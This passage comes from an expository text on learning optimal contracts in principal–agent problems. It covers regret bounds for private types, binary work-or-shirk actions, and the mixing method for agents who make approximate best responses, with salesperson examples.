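The regret is of order N^(3/4), multiplied by β and a polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes. If the principal knows β, a version of the method finds a contract within η of the best capped contract using a number of agents proportional to 1/η⁴. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many agents, compared with four times as many when she sees types and learns a linear contract. The algorithm also takes too long to run on large problems, and known hardness results make a fast one unlikely.

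*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* drops the density assumption but lets the agent only work or shirk. A contract affects his choice only through the gap between his expected pay for working and for shirking, so the principal can search over this one number. For each gap, a linear program finds the cheapest contract. The expected payment can rise very steeply with the gap, so evenly spaced gaps don't work. Instead, the algorithm places the points by height, as in Høgsgaard's proof, picking a new gap each time the expected payment has risen by ε. This gives about 1/ε contracts to try and regret of order √(N/ε) + εN, or N^(2/3) when ε = N^(−1/3).

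This bound holds for any sequence of types, even one chosen to make learning difficult. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, even if the types are random draws from a continuous distribution.

The last column of the table gives the regret per agent after a million agents, without constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Regret | Lower bound | Per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General types, capped contracts, m outcomes | N^(1 − 1/(2m + 1)) | N^(1 − 1/(m + 2)) | 0.52 for m = 10 |
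| General types, linear contracts | N^(2/3) | N^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| One private cost, n actions, limited density | N^(3/4) | no matching bound | 0.03 |
| One private cost, two actions, any sequence | N^(2/3) | N^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| One private cost, two actions, same type every time | √N | √N | 0.001 |

In the last row, the principal deals repeatedly with an agent whose cost never changes. She offers a contract under which he works only if his cost is below some level, watches the outcomes for a while, and then tests a higher or lower level. Each test halves the range of possible costs. This method assumes he responds to each contract as if it were the last. A salesperson who expected to be tested again might shirk so that the company would overestimate his cost and pay him more.

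Even after many tests, the principal's estimate of the cost will be slightly wrong. If she offered the cheapest contract for that estimate, a small error could lead the agent to shirk, so the algorithm finishes by adding a safety margin.

### Agents who don't quite optimise

The same kind of margin protects a principal whose agent makes small mistakes. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, assume that the agent takes whichever action is worst for the principal among those that earn him within δ of his best payoff. The agent may have misread the contract, or the principal may have misjudged the agent's costs.

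Start with a known type and rewards between 0 and 1. Let p be an optimal contract for an agent who makes no mistakes, a the action he takes under it, and V the principal's profit. She replaces p with

p′ = (1 − √δ)·p + √δ·r,

which moves every payment a fraction √δ of the way towards her reward. As in the approximation scheme for types that differ only in cost, this gives the agent a stake of √δ in the profit that his action would bring her under p.

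Suppose he takes action b under p′. Under p, action b was no better for him than a. Under p′, it is at most δ worse than a. His stake in her profit therefore can't make a better than b by more than δ:

√δ · [F(a)·(r − p) − F(b)·(r − p)] ≤ δ.

Dividing by √δ shows that b would bring her at least V − √δ under the old contract. Under the new one, she keeps a fraction 1 − √δ of that, so her profit is at least

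(1 − √δ)(V − √δ) = V − √δ·(1 + V) + δ.

Since V is at most 1, she loses at most 2√δ − δ. For δ = 0.01, she moves the payments a tenth of the way towards the rewards and loses at most 0.19, or 0.14 if V is 0.5. To bring the worst-case loss down to 0.02, δ has to be about 0.0001. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that in some problems with many actions, the loss comes arbitrarily close to 2√δ − δ whatever contract the principal offers.

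In most problems, mixing is more cautious than necessary. If the company knows it faces the low-cost salesperson, it normally pays him 2 per sale and earns 6.4. Rewards go up to 10 in this example, so with δ = 0.01 he may choose an action that leaves him up to 0.1 worse off than his best option. Mixing raises the payment to 2.80 and leaves the company with 5.76. A payment of 2.17 would be enough to make working better for him than shirking by 0.1, and would leave the company with 6.27.

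For a known type, Bacchiocchi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best such contract. It solves n + 1 linear programs for every pair consisting of the agent's best action and the worst action he might take instead. With five actions (n = 5), that makes 150 programs.

### Which guarantees survive private types

Mixing also works when the type is private. The new contract depends only on the old contract and the rewards, so the principal can use it without knowing the agent's type. The derivation above holds for each type separately, so the limit on her loss also holds on average across types. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove a version for private types with a loss of at most 2√δ.

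For a linear contract, mixing only raises the share. With δ = 0.01, a 20 per cent commission rises to 28 per cent, and the company's average profit from the two types of salesperson falls from 4.0 to 3.6. Without the increase, the smallest mistake by a low-cost salesperson could cut the average to 1.6, as shown earlier.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that the exact algorithm works for a known type, but they don't extend it to private types. A fast version for many private types is unlikely to exist, because with a very small δ it would find a nearly optimal single contract for agents who make no mistakes, and that problem is NP-hard.

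Bacchiocchi and colleagues allow both private types and mistakes when the principal sees only outcomes. If payments lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm's regret against the best contract for agents who make mistakes of size δ is of order N^(1 − 1/(2(m + 1))). Against the best contract for agents who make no mistakes, the regret is larger by up to 2√δ per agent. More data reduces the first regret per agent, but the additional loss remains as long as agents make mistakes of size δ.
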